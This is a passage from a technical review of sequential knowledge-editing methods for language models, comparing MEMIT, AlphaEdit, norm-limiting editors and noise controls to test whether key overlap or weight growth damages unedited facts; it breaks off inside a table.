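An editor can also avoid overlap with its own earlier work. MEMIT's update for edit t then becomes

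ΔWₜ = δₜkₜᵀ (kₜkₜᵀ + Σₛ<ₜ kₛkₛᵀ + λC)⁻¹

The only addition is the sum over past keys, which makes the editor avoid directions that earlier edits used. Liu and colleagues call this history-aware editing, and their results on Llama-3-8B show how much it can matter. They also compared edits at the last token of the subject's name with edits at the last token of the prompt.

| Edits | Token edited | Past keys protected | Efficacy | MMLU score |
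|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Subject | No | 79.7% | 57.0 |
| 300 | Subject | Yes | 96.8% | 60.1 |
| 300 | End of prompt | No | 26.3% | 46.7 |
| 300 | End of prompt | Yes | 54.7% | 49.5 |
| 2,000 | Subject | No | 0.0% | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | Subject | Yes | 95.6% | 59.8 |
| 2,000 | End of prompt | No | 0.0% | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | End of prompt | Yes | 0.0% | 10.0 |

The MMLU figures are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the four answer letters. A score of 10 is about what a model would get by always choosing the same letter, so these models had collapsed completely.

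Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so edits at the end of the prompt have much more similar keys than edits at the subject. Making 300 edits at the end of the prompt lowered the MMLU score more than making 300 at the subject, as the overlap explanation predicts. However, moving the edit to another token also changes the search for target values, and the weights may have grown faster too.

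Protecting past edits would obviously help the model remember them. It is less obvious why it should preserve general abilities, since MMLU questions have nothing to do with the edited facts. Liu and colleagues argue that the reason is a smaller total change to the weights. They prove that after any number of edits above one,

‖Σₜ ΔWₜ‖ (history-aware) < ‖Σₜ ΔWₜ‖ (ordinary)

provided that the updates do not conflict, meaning that ⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩ is never negative for any pair. The idea of the proof is that the extra term turns each new update away from earlier ones, which reduces the inner products that make the total grow.

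A small example shows the effect of the assumption. Let λC = I and suppose two edits have the same key, of length 1, and residuals of length 2. If both residuals point the same way, an ordinary editor makes two changes of norm 1, for a total of 2. The history-aware editor makes changes of 1 and 0.67, so protection reduces the total norm to 1.67. If the second residual reverses the first, the ordinary editor's changes cancel, but the history-aware editor's changes only partly cancel, so protection increases the total norm from 0 to 0.33.

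If the two keys are perpendicular instead, both editors make identical changes and the totals are equal. The strict inequality in the theorem therefore requires some overlap between edits. The theorem describes one way that overlap enlarges the weights, but it doesn't establish whether the overlap or the enlarged weights lower MMLU scores.

The non-conflict assumption is also strong, because it has to hold for every pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail badly when several edits concern one subject or when the editor uses the end of the prompt, so their measurements matter. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norm of the total change stayed lower with history-aware editing than without it, and the gap widened as edits accumulated.

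### The random-key control

Adding past keys to the formula also tends to make updates smaller in general, because it enlarges the matrix inside the inverse. To check whether smaller updates alone are enough to limit the damage, Liu and colleagues built a control called MEMIT-R, which replaces the t − 1 past keys with the same number of keys from the subjects of randomly chosen edits. In another control, they doubled MEMIT's preservation weight from 15,000 to 30,000, which shrinks every update without using any past keys.

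A plot shows the results over 2,000 edits, without exact values. Both controls somewhat reduced the growth of the total change but noticeably worsened editing performance. Real past keys reduced the growth while keeping efficacy high.

MEMIT-R tests whether it matters that the protected keys are the ones earlier edits used. The comparison keeps the number of keys and the kind of token they come from the same, so more conservative updates in general can't explain the advantage of protecting the keys from earlier edits. This is good evidence that overlap between edits causes both the loss of earlier edits and part of the weight growth.

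But the history-aware model had both less key overlap and a smaller weight norm, so the control doesn't show which one caused the loss of general abilities. It would do so only if the two models had reached the same norm. MEMIT-R also gives the past edits some protection, because the random subjects' keys it protects overlap a little with the real past keys. This would make the history-aware model's measured advantage too small.

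### How well protection works over longer sequences

BetaEdit, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose, combines these ideas. It restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to the sampled keys, protects past keys in the formula, and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it covers past edits too. The researchers applied edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 89.0% and the MMLU score was 59.0. After 10,000, efficacy was 73.2% and the MMLU score was 57.4.

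Removing either the penalty or the recomputed projector made Llama-3-8B collapse by 5,000 edits, with an efficacy of zero and an MMLU score of 10. At the same point, GPT-J's efficacy was still 95.9% without the penalty and 96.2% without the recomputed projector, compared with 96.6% for the full method. GPT-J's MMLU score was about 25 throughout, roughly what random guessing gives, so MMLU could not have revealed moderate damage.

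The comparison with other editors also depends on the model. When every editor protected past keys, MEMIT's efficacy was 87.1% after 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, while AlphaEdit's had fallen to zero. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's was 95.9% and MEMIT's was 74.5%. Efficacy can evidently stay high through thousands of edits without a projector, and AlphaEdit's projector may even have done harm on Llama-3-8B.

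Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, also remove the directions of past keys from the projector after every batch. If P is the old projector and Q is an orthonormal basis for the part of the latest keys that P still allowed, the new projector is P − QQᵀ. They prove that if the editor discards nothing in this step, the updated projector blocks exactly the directions spanned by the sampled keys and the keys of all past edits. In practice the editor ignores small components for numerical stability, and a second theorem bounds the resulting error.

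As evidence that AlphaEdit needs this, Lyu and colleagues report that ‖PKₚ‖ grows with the number of edits and becomes several orders of magnitude larger than in EvoEdit. They describe the growth as drift in the null space, but the norm would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits even without drift, because AlphaEdit's projector is fixed and Kₚ gains a column with each edit. The measure does show that AlphaEdit's projector does not protect past keys, so the editor has to rely on the Kₚ term to protect them.

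### The capacity limit

*ROSE* (2026), which edits models that take images as well as text, notes that exact protection allows only the zero update once the protected directions fill the space. Since K₀K₀ᵀ was found to have full rank, exactly protecting all the sampled keys would rule out even the first edit, so every working projector has to leave some keys partly exposed.

Protecting only past edits increases the norm of a new edit by an amount that is easy to estimate. Suppose n past keys point in random directions in a space of dₘ dimensions, with n below dₘ. They span n dimensions, so a random new key has, on average, a share n/dₘ of its squared length inside that span. The remaining 1 − n/dₘ lies in the permitted subspace, so the norm of an exact edit rises by a factor of about 1/√(1 − n/dₘ).

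| Protected edits | Share of a new key blocked, Llama-3-8B (14,336 dimensions) | Increase in update norm | Share blocked, GPT-2 XL (6,400 dimensions) | Increase in update norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 1.04 times | 16% | 1.09 times |
| 5,000 | 35% | 1.24 times | 78% | 2.14 times |
| 10,000 | 70% | 1.82 times | 100% | No exact edit possible |

In Llama-3-8B, the norm of an exact edit doubles at about 10,750 protected edits. The increase is negligible for the first 1,000 to 2,000, which is another reason to run overlap tests on short sequences of edits.

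The table is a rough guide because real keys are not random. Keys that share directions use up the space more slowly, but more of a new key's length then lies in the blocked part. A tester can calculate ‖Pkₑ‖ directly for each edit.

Exact protection makes the total change smaller, because it makes the updates perpendicular to each other. For example, 10,000 such edits to Llama-3-8B, with keys and residuals of length 1, would produce a total change with a norm of about 131, compared with about 1,005 for the same number of slightly aligned updates in the earlier example. So projection can make individual edits larger while making their sum much smaller, and "the norm" in a paper's results could refer to either.

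*ROSE* suggests making room by compressing the record of past edits and protecting only its leading directions. This postpones the limit but leaves the dropped directions unprotected.

### Making the residuals orthogonal

The remaining approach accepts that keys will overlap and tries to stop the errors from adding up. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, the published version of the DeltaEdit paper, write each update as αβᵀ. Here α is the residual, and β determines how strongly each key triggers it. They define the noise that edit e suffers as the extra squared displacement caused by all the other edits, which expands to

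noiseₑ = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎≠₍ₑ,ₑ₎ (kₑ · βᵢ)(αᵢ · αⱼ)(βⱼ · kₑ)

The factors kₑ · βᵢ measure wrongly activated keys, that is, key overlap. The factor αᵢ · αⱼ measures overlap between residuals.

The preprint reports the average wrong activation when Cao and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time.

| Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0215 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.2001 | 0.0044 |
| 3,000 | 0.4809 | 0.0023 |

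As in GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit activated far fewer wrong keys than MEMIT, but its performance still declined. Its average wrong-key activation fell as edits accumulated, but the total rose. Multiplying the average by the number of other edits gives a total of about 2 after 200 edits and about 7 after 3,000. This growing overlap could have caused at least part of the decline.

In MEMIT's figures, the average overlap rose more than twentyfold as the sample of edits grew. It should have stayed about the same if β depended only on fixed keys and a fixed C. The rise is probably because MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, so changes in the lower layers alter the keys that reach the higher ones and make them more alike. High overlap late in a sequence may therefore be a result of damage as well as a cause. Measuring p on the unedited model, or editing only one layer, avoids this confusion.

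DeltaEdit uses AlphaEdit's β and changes only the search for α. When past edits disturb the new key's output by more than a moving threshold, it restricts α to directions perpendicular to the outputs of past updates. The restriction excludes at most three-quarters of the dimensions.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 93.87% of edits with DeltaEdit and 77.07% with AlphaEdit. Bystander prompts kept their original top answer in 34.20% of cases with DeltaEdit and 17.59% with AlphaEdit. In GPT-2 XL, the first measure, efficacy, rose from 85.93% to 93.80%, but the second hardly changed, at 53.28% against 53.18%. The preprint's text gives the efficacy gain for Llama-3-8B as 43.52%, which contradicts its table. The published version corrects it to 16.8%.

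Because both editors use the same rule for β, the comparison is good evidence that the direction of the residuals matters. It doesn't remove key overlap, though. Even if all the residuals were perpendicular, the noise would still contain

Σᵢ≠ₑ (kₑ · βᵢ)² ‖αᵢ‖²

which depends on key overlap and residual length. Nor can all the residuals be perpendicular in a long sequence. Values in GPT-2 XL have 1,600 entries, so at most 1,600 of the 3,000 residuals could be, and DeltaEdit's limit of three-quarters stops it at 1,200 protected directions.

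The DeltaEdit comparison also does not control for weight growth. The squared norm of the total change contains the terms (δᵢ · δⱼ)(uᵢ · uⱼ), which vanish when residuals are perpendicular, so DeltaEdit should slow weight growth as well as reduce interference. Restricting the search could also change the length of individual residuals. Direction and length changed together in *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025), where target values computed from the MLP's output alone were less similar to each other than those from attention outputs, but also much shorter. An experiment on residual direction therefore needs to hold residual length constant and report the norm ratio for both editors.

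## Tests that limit norm growth

If weight growth causes the damage to bystander facts, preventing that growth should protect them even when their keys overlap with those of the edited facts. Norm limits do keep models working through thousands more edits, but many bystander facts still change. Even when a norm limit reduces the damage, overlap could still be the cause, because a smaller edit does less damage at the same overlap.

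Researchers have limited norm growth in several ways. Norm-Anchor Scaling, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, rescales each target value to a fixed length. ENCORE, an editor from Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, penalizes weight changes. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weights by matrices that cannot change the norm. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRUNE, which damps the largest parts of the total change. RECT, from Gu, Xu and colleagues, removes minor entries from each update. A tester could also shrink the whole matrix after editing.

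The table lists these methods roughly in order of how purely they change size.

| Method | What it limits | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the edited matrix | The norm of the final weights | The original weights shrink too |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | The length of each target value | The direction of the residual |
| Frobenius penalty (ENCORE) | The size of each update | The update's direction, and so key overlap |
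| PRUNE | The largest components of the total change | The balance between directions in that change |
| Orthogonal multiplication (MOSE) | The norm, exactly | Which bystanders an edit disturbs |
| RECT | The number of weights that change | The update's direction and rank |

### Rescaling target values

Norm-Anchor Scaling first measures how long target values normally are. Liu, Zhu and colleagues run the search for target values on 1,000 random facts in the unedited model and take the root mean square length, τ. During the sequence, the editor finds each target v̂ as usual, then rescales it:

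vₑ = τ v̂ / ‖v̂‖

This breaks the feedback loop between weights and values, because targets no longer get longer as the weights grow. The norm should level off once the matrix's outputs for new keys have an average squared length of τ², because the average edit then adds nothing to the squared norm.

The method doesn't change the key or C, so in a single-layer editor every bystander's p stays the same, but it does change the residual's direction. Suppose the old value is (3, 0), the search returns (3, 4) and τ is 3. The rescaled target is (1.8, 2.4), so the residual changes from (0, 4) to (−1.2, 2.4). The new residual is shorter, but it also removes part of the old value.

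Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 20,877 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. The table shows specificity, the CounterFact locality score.

| Model | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.8% | 49.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 48.7% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 83.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.7% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |

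The editor labeled "NAS" in the paper's main table is AlphaEdit with anchoring, a detail given only in an appendix. Its 60.4% should therefore be compared with AlphaEdit's 50.0%. Comparing it with MEMIT's 49.1% would mix the effect of anchoring with the difference between AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which matters most for Qwen2.5-7B.

In Llama-3-8B, anchoring recovered 10.5 of the 39.8 points that AlphaEdit lost, about a quarter. In the other models it recovered between a tenth and a quarter. The true benefit in Llama-3-8B could be larger, because AlphaEdit's score had fallen to chance and further disturbance would hardly have lowered it. Efficacy improved much more, from 66.3% to 98.0%.

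### What the remaining gap means

Even with anchoring, specificity in Llama-3-8B was 29.4 points below its starting level. Scores on most general language tasks stayed stable through the whole sequence of edits, whereas without anchoring they fell to near zero, typically within 4,000 edits. Norm dominance should weaken facts and general abilities alike, so it is a poor explanation for a loss that mainly affects neighboring facts, and key overlap is a better candidate.

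But the 29.4 points don't measure how much of the damage came from overlap. Anchoring kept the norm within a narrow band but not constant, and the size of the anchored residuals still multiplied any overlap. The sequence also covered most of CounterFact, so some of the neighboring subjects may have been edited. The researchers didn't report p for the neighbors that changed.

MEMIT's results with anchoring also suggest that something besides norm growth causes damage. Liu, Zhu and colleagues define collapse as the first checkpoint where the overall score is 60 or lower. In Llama-3-8B, anchoring delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without anchoring, but with it did not collapse within the sequence. Unlike standard MEMIT, AlphaEdit protects the keys of past edits, so overlap between edits could explain why MEMIT still failed early. AlphaEdit's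 size penalty could also explain the difference.

In the headline result, anchoring raised average success across four editors from 51.9% to 89.3%, measured at the point where each editor collapsed without anchoring. Measuring there makes anchoring look especially effective, because any delay in collapse is bound to produce a large gain at that point.

### Evidence that size matters

In the experiment on edit order, MEMIT's score after 300 edits fell to 51.5 when the facts needing the largest changes came first. The cause may have been unusually high key overlap among those facts, and anchoring helps settle whether it was. With anchoring, MEMIT scored 90.9 on the same 300 facts, also with the largest changes first, so their keys alone can't explain the drop. It scored 90.6 in the dataset's own order. Anchoring protected less well after 1,000 edits, when MEMIT scored 80.3 in the dataset's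 order and 68.6 with the largest changes first.

Anchoring's benefit also doesn't seem to come from making every edit weaker from the start. When 1,000 edits were each made to a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B, anchoring changed MEMIT's locality from 88.7% to 88.6% and AlphaEdit's from 86.7% to 86.6%. It did not reduce either editor's efficacy. Even among the quarter of edits that anchoring shortened most, locality rose by less than one percentage point.

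The exact length of the target values matters little within a moderate range. Raising the anchor by 28%, from 4.64 to 5.95, left the overall score after 4,000 edits between 83.0 and 83.9. Preventing runaway growth seems to matter more than choosing the shortest possible targets. However, a small loss of locality might not show in the overall score if longer targets also made edits more reliable.

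### How a norm penalty changes direction

ENCORE adds λₙ‖ΔW‖² to MEMIT's objective, where λₙ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single edit, the solution is

ΔW = δkₑᵀ(λC + λₙI + kₑkₑᵀ)⁻¹

Writing A = λC + λₙI, this simplifies to

ΔW = δ(A⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (1 + kₑᵀA⁻¹kₑ)

The penalty increases A, which shortens the update and changes its direction from C⁻¹kₑ to A⁻¹kₑ. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue c, the editor divides the key's component by λc + λₙ instead of λc. When λₙ is large, this divisor is nearly the same in every direction, so the update points closer to the raw key and loses some of the protection that C⁻¹ gives to ordinary text.

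In the earlier example, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and kₑ = (1, 1). With λ = 1, a penalty of 10 has these effects:

| Measure, as a share of ‖δ‖ | No penalty | λₙ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 50% | 8.3% |
| Movement of the edited key's output | 50% | 9.1% |
| Movement of a bystander at (1, 0) | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Movement of a bystander at (0, 1) | 50% | 8.3% |

The update is one-sixth as large, but the first bystander moves about 66% farther. A norm penalty can therefore increase the damage to some facts.

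The tilt may be large in practice. For Llama-3-8B, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues set λ to 15,000 and λₙ to 20, so the penalty outweighs the protection of sampled keys wherever c is below about 0.0013. Yang, Fu and colleagues found that nearly all key directions in the instruction-tuned version of this model have eigenvalues below 0.01. If both papers scale C in the same way, the penalty could outweigh the protection in a large share of these directions.

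### ENCORE's results after 10,000 edits

ENCORE combines the penalty with early stopping, which ends the search for a target value once the new answer is the most probable in every search context, or a few steps later. The researchers tested each part separately on 10,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100.

| Model and score | MEMIT | With early stopping | With norm penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
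| Llama-3-8B, efficacy | 49.7% | 65.8% | 85.7% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, locality | 51.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, efficacy | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, locality | 61.0% | 65.9% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, efficacy | 94.0% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, locality | 57.9% | 61.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% |

The penalty clearly raised locality in only one of the three models. In Llama-2-7B, it lowered locality slightly and raised efficacy by 10 points. These results give little support to the idea that norm growth is the main reason bystander facts change.

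In Llama-2-7B, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement on the six general tasks, while Llama-3-8B needed both the penalty and early stopping to keep its scores. Each task had only 100 questions, so small differences between versions mean little.

The penalty also limits the change from each batch rather than the total change, so the norm can still grow slowly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested ENCORE on WikiBigEdit, a long stream of real changes to Wikidata, and ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 single edits. After 32,541 edits, its locality was 2.9%, compared with 45.9% when they added anchoring.

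### Overfitting as a third possible cause

Early stopping suggests another explanation for spillover. The usual search runs longer than it needs to, so it may find a value that promotes the new answer too strongly or in too many contexts. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues call this overfitting. In their Malaysia example, an overfitted residual might make "Singapore" more likely wherever the edit has any effect, even for countries whose keys barely overlap with Malaysia's.

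Early stopping greatly lowered the probability of the edited answers. In Llama-3-8B, the average fell to 0.61 with EMMET, 0.41 with MEMIT and 0.33 with AlphaEdit, closer to the unedited model's average of 0.49 for facts it already recalls.

Locality improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and editor after 10,000 edits. The largest gain was with AlphaEdit in Llama-2-7B, from 53.8% to 62.9%. The exception was MEMIT in Llama-3-8B, where locality fell by about one percentage point. The improvement is more consistent than the effect of the norm penalty, which suggests that the search for target values causes some of the spillover.

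The benefit of early stopping doesn't establish that overfitting is separate from size. A search that stops early has fewer steps to move away from the old value, so it probably produces a shorter residual. To separate the two, a tester could shorten the fully optimized residual to the length of the early-stopped one. If both gave the same locality, length would explain the benefit. If the early-stopped residual still did better, its direction would matter too.

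### Why the penalty helps MEMIT most

In an appendix, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues report that the penalty is much less effective with EMMET and AlphaEdit. They leave the theoretical reasons open, but the formulas suggest an explanation.

A penalty can make MEMIT take a shorter step, but EMMET's exact constraint rules that out. For one edit, EMMET's update with a penalty becomes

ΔW = δ(A⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀA⁻¹kₑ)

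EMMET still moves the edited key's output by the full δ, so the penalty can reduce the norm only by changing the update's direction. In the same example, a penalty of 10 lowers the norm from 0.99‖δ‖ to 0.91‖δ‖ but raises the overlap with the bystander at (1, 0) from 1% to 9%. The penalty therefore makes the update slightly smaller but increases its interference with ordinary keys.

The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. In Llama-2-7B, EMMET's locality was 58.1% without a penalty, 54.4% with λₙ = 20 and 53.7% with λₙ = 100. Neither setting noticeably improved general abilities, and the weaker penalty made them worse. But in the paper's main results, EMMET's locality in the same model without a penalty was 55.8%, so differences of two or three points may come from variation between runs.

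AlphaEdit already has a size penalty, and adding another only strengthens it. AlphaEdit's scores hardly change over a wide range of penalty strengths, so a stronger penalty may improve them little.

### Damage at a constant norm

MOSE replaces W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The weight norm therefore stays exactly the same, and so does the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions.)

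To find R, the editor puts the current outputs for protected keys and edited keys in one matrix, X, and the desired outputs in another, Y. It then minimizes ‖RX − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices R. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ.

MOSE is a stricter test than the others because it multiplies the weights W by an orthogonal matrix R, so ‖RWk‖ = ‖Wk‖ for every key k. The edited layer can't return a longer value for any given key, so it can't dominate the residual stream by enlarging its output. Any spillover must come from changes in the output's direction.

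Xu and colleagues made 4,000 sequential edits to each model. On CounterFact, MOSE's locality was 89.7% for Llama-3-8B and 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 78.3% and 84.2% for AlphaEdit. On a harder dataset of edits that change definitions of concepts, MOSE's locality was 68.6% and 70.7%. The models retained 95.73% of their general abilities across four tasks.

Some answers therefore changed even though the norm and condition number did not, which shows that spillover does not require growth. It is less clear how much damage built up. Xu and colleagues describe locality as agreement with the model before any edits, but their formula compares the model after each edit with the model just before that edit. If they used this formula to score locality, the figures could greatly understate gradual damage over the 4,000 edits.

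MOSE's advantage over AlphaEdit is not good evidence that norm growth caused AlphaEdit's losses either, because the methods differ in other ways. MOSE also chooses a layer for each fact and edits the two layers next to it, and it did worse in an ablation that used one fixed layer. Multiplying the weights W by an orthogonal matrix R also changes how edits interfere. A bystander's output moves by (R − I)Wk, which depends on its key k only through its value Wk. For example, a 90-degree rotation that takes the value (1, 0) to (0, 1) also takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0), even if the keys behind the two values have zero overlap.

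Orthogonal multiplication also keeps any value from moving more than twice its original length, however many edits the sequence contains. With an additive editor, the interference sum has no such limit. MOSE therefore prevents norm growth and bounds interference at the same time.

### PRUNE and the condition number

Ma, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of general abilities to a rising condition number. They prove an upper bound on how much a key would have to change for the edited matrix to return the same value as before, and this bound is larger when the condition number is higher.

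The theorem does not prove that a high condition number causes damage, because it only gives an upper bound, which can rise while the actual change stays small. It also describes an adjustment the model does not make, since a single-layer edit leaves the bystander's key fixed.

The condition number is also hard to separate from growth in these experiments. When Ma, Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B, the largest singular value of the edited matrix kept rising while the smallest hardly changed. With MEMIT, the largest singular value of the total change rose from 23.4 after 100 edits to 935 after 200. A condition number that rises this way mainly reflects growth in one direction.

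PRUNE acts on the total change after all the edits are finished. If one of its singular values σ exceeds the largest singular value of the original matrix, σₘₐₓ, PRUNE replaces it with

σₘₐₓ + log σ − log σₘₐₓ

The base of the logarithm determines the strength of the damping. With natural logarithms and σₘₐₓ = 10, a singular value of 935 would become about 14.5.

PRUNE can partly repair a badly damaged model. After 200 ROME edits to concept definitions in Llama-2-7B, it raised locality from 5.3% to 46.7% and efficacy from 10.1% to 35.8%. Some of the lost answers were evidently still recoverable from the edited weights.

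PRUNE doesn't isolate the effect of norm growth, because the largest singular values arise where many edits have similar keys and residuals. Ma, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the same edit repeated N times, which multiplies its largest singular value by N. Damping these singular values reduces the norm and also removes the interference that overlapping edits have built up.

Restricting the direction of updates can also help without directly limiting size. REVIVE, the method in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protects the main singular directions of the original weights. In long runs on Llama 3, it improved efficacy on CounterFact by an average of 75.1%.

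### Removing parts of an update

RECT ranks the entries of each update by the relative change they make to the corresponding weights, keeps the top k%, and sets the rest to zero. Gu, Xu and colleagues report that RECT preserves over 94% of editing performance while reducing harm to general abilities.

Setting entries to zero always reduces an update's norm, but it can also create spillover. For example, an update with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1) doesn't change the value of a bystander with key (0.2, −1), because both rows give zero when multiplied by that key. If the original weights are all equal, the entry 0.1 has the smallest relative change. After RECT sets it to zero, the second row gives 0.1, so the bystander's value changes. The new update is no longer rank one, and p no longer predicts which facts the update will disturb.

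In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) confine each target value to a few important dimensions, which shortens it but also changes its direction. In a separate test, they zeroed more and more columns of the update and found that the values the model recalled moved back toward those of the unedited model. They attribute this to the smaller norm. But each column multiplies one entry of the incoming key, so removing columns also removes some of the key overlap.

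These restraints may only delay the problem in a long sequence of edits, since Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that the restraints do not change the growth rates in the base editors' upper bounds.

### Shrinking the whole matrix

A purer test would multiply the final matrix by c = ‖W₀‖/‖Wₙ‖, which returns the norm ratio to 1. Every output of the edited layer then shrinks by the same factor. If a bystander's original value is (3, 0) and interference has added (0, 3), halving the output changes it from (3, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), which still points in the wrong direction.

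Shrinking the edited layer's output should restore some of the lost abilities if that output was so large that it outweighed the other layers, but it should help much less if overlap had turned the values in the wrong direction. For a fair comparison, the tester should also multiply the unedited matrix by c and measure the harm from scaling alone.

No published study appears to have done this. Ma, Wang and colleagues avoided reducing the singular values of the whole edited matrix because that would also damage the original weights. The control on the unedited matrix would show how serious that damage is.

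Shrinking only the total change, to W₀ + c(Wₙ − W₀), would be a different test. It would reduce both the norm of the change and every bystander's displacement by the factor c.

### The main trap in reading norm limits

Most norm limits shorten residuals. Halving a residual also halves how far the edit moves every overlapping bystander, without changing p. Better locality under a norm limit therefore doesn't refute the overlap explanation.

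The same problem affects measurements inside the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's outputs for 1,000 unedited facts. After 500 MEMIT edits, the outputs had shifted far from where they started, but with anchoring they stayed close. They take this as support for the norm explanation, but the overlap explanation also predicts it, because shorter residuals cause smaller shifts in the outputs for every unedited fact whose key overlaps with an edited one.

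To separate the two, a tester should make the same edits in the same order with and without the limit, and record every bystander's displacement in both runs. If the limit works only by reducing interference in the edited layer, bystanders with equal displacement should show equal damage in both runs. If they show less damage in the limited run, growth does some harm of its own. This would appear as a lower intercept aₙ in the regression described earlier.

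The damage that remains under the limit can also help identify the cause. In the anchored Llama-3-8B model, a tester could sort the neighboring facts by their total squared overlap with all the edits. If the 29.4-point loss fell mainly on the facts with the most overlap, that would be strong evidence that overlap caused it. If it fell equally on facts with almost no overlap, even at the other words in the prompt, it would need another explanation.

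## Tests that match the norm with random or redirected changes

A tester can keep the size of the weight change and alter its direction. If weight norm alone causes the damage, random noise of the same norm should do as much harm as the edits. In published experiments it does far less harm, so direction matters. But noise of equal norm can change the layer's outputs much less than the edits do, so a harmless result doesn't rule out that the edits do damage by enlarging those outputs.

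### Building the controls

For each edited matrix, the tester computes the total change, Wₙ − W₀, and its Frobenius norm F. The tester then adds low-rank random noise, scaled to norm F, to the same matrix in an unedited copy of the model, and runs the same evaluation on the edited model and the noisy one.

One further control, a severity sweep, repeats the test with weaker and stronger noise so the tester can compare the edits with noise that does equal damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers a template, with noise at five levels between 0.9% and 2.5% of each layer's norm. A second control shuffles the edits' targets, giving each subject the new answer meant for another. This keeps the edited keys but changes the residuals.

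A random control needs several draws. *DV-Lens* (2026) matched random changes to deliberate ones in total norm and column by column, and discarded pairs that differed by more than 2.5%. The deliberate changes succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%, but each comparison used only one random draw. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) averaged over 20 draws in its study of fine-tuned models for satellite data.

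Random changes can also have systematic effects. In *PAWP-TTS* (2026), a ROME-style edit to a speech model lengthened pauses 27 times as much as other sounds. But a random edit of equal norm gave a lower error rate on Nepali sounds, 4.84% against 4.93%. The model made every sound too short, and the random edit happened to lengthen them all slightly.

### Matched noise after 1,000 edits

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) used all three controls. The main experiment made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested 174 facts about subjects that the edits did not mention. The unedited model answered all 174 correctly and confidently.

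In each test, Anand gave the model a passage that either agreed with its remembered answer or contradicted it. Anand then measured how strongly the model favored the passage's answer over the competing one, using the difference between their log-probabilities (the margin).

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the margins across facts after editing, divided by its value before. Selective-prediction error is the average error rate as the model answers more and more of the decisions, starting with the most confident, which are those with the largest margins. It rises when the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. Multiplying all the margins by the same number doesn't affect it.

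The table includes two versions of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights. The spread ratios are for passages that make a false claim.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread ratio | Rise in selective-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Norm-matched noise | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
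| LoRA, gentle settings | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

MEMIT raised selective-prediction error about twenty times as much as norm-matched noise did, so the size of a weight change in a given set of layers doesn't determine how much harm it does. The edits also affected how the model handled evidence about unedited facts, which an ordinary locality score would not measure.

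However, the table has only one row of noise for four editors, whose updates probably differ in norm, so the noise can closely match at most one of them. The MMLU scores are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions, so MEMIT's score would be only nine correct answers below the unedited model's.

The result also doesn't establish key overlap as the cause. Anand did not compute p for the 174 facts. With the gentle LoRA settings, selective-prediction error rose by 0.118 on facts that shared neither a subject nor a relation with the edits, compared with 0.002 for noise. Damage this widespread could come from many small overlaps, but it would also be expected under norm dominance.

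### Stronger noise

In the severity sweep, Anand increased the noise until it clearly harmed the model.

| Severity setting | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6450 | 10.37 |
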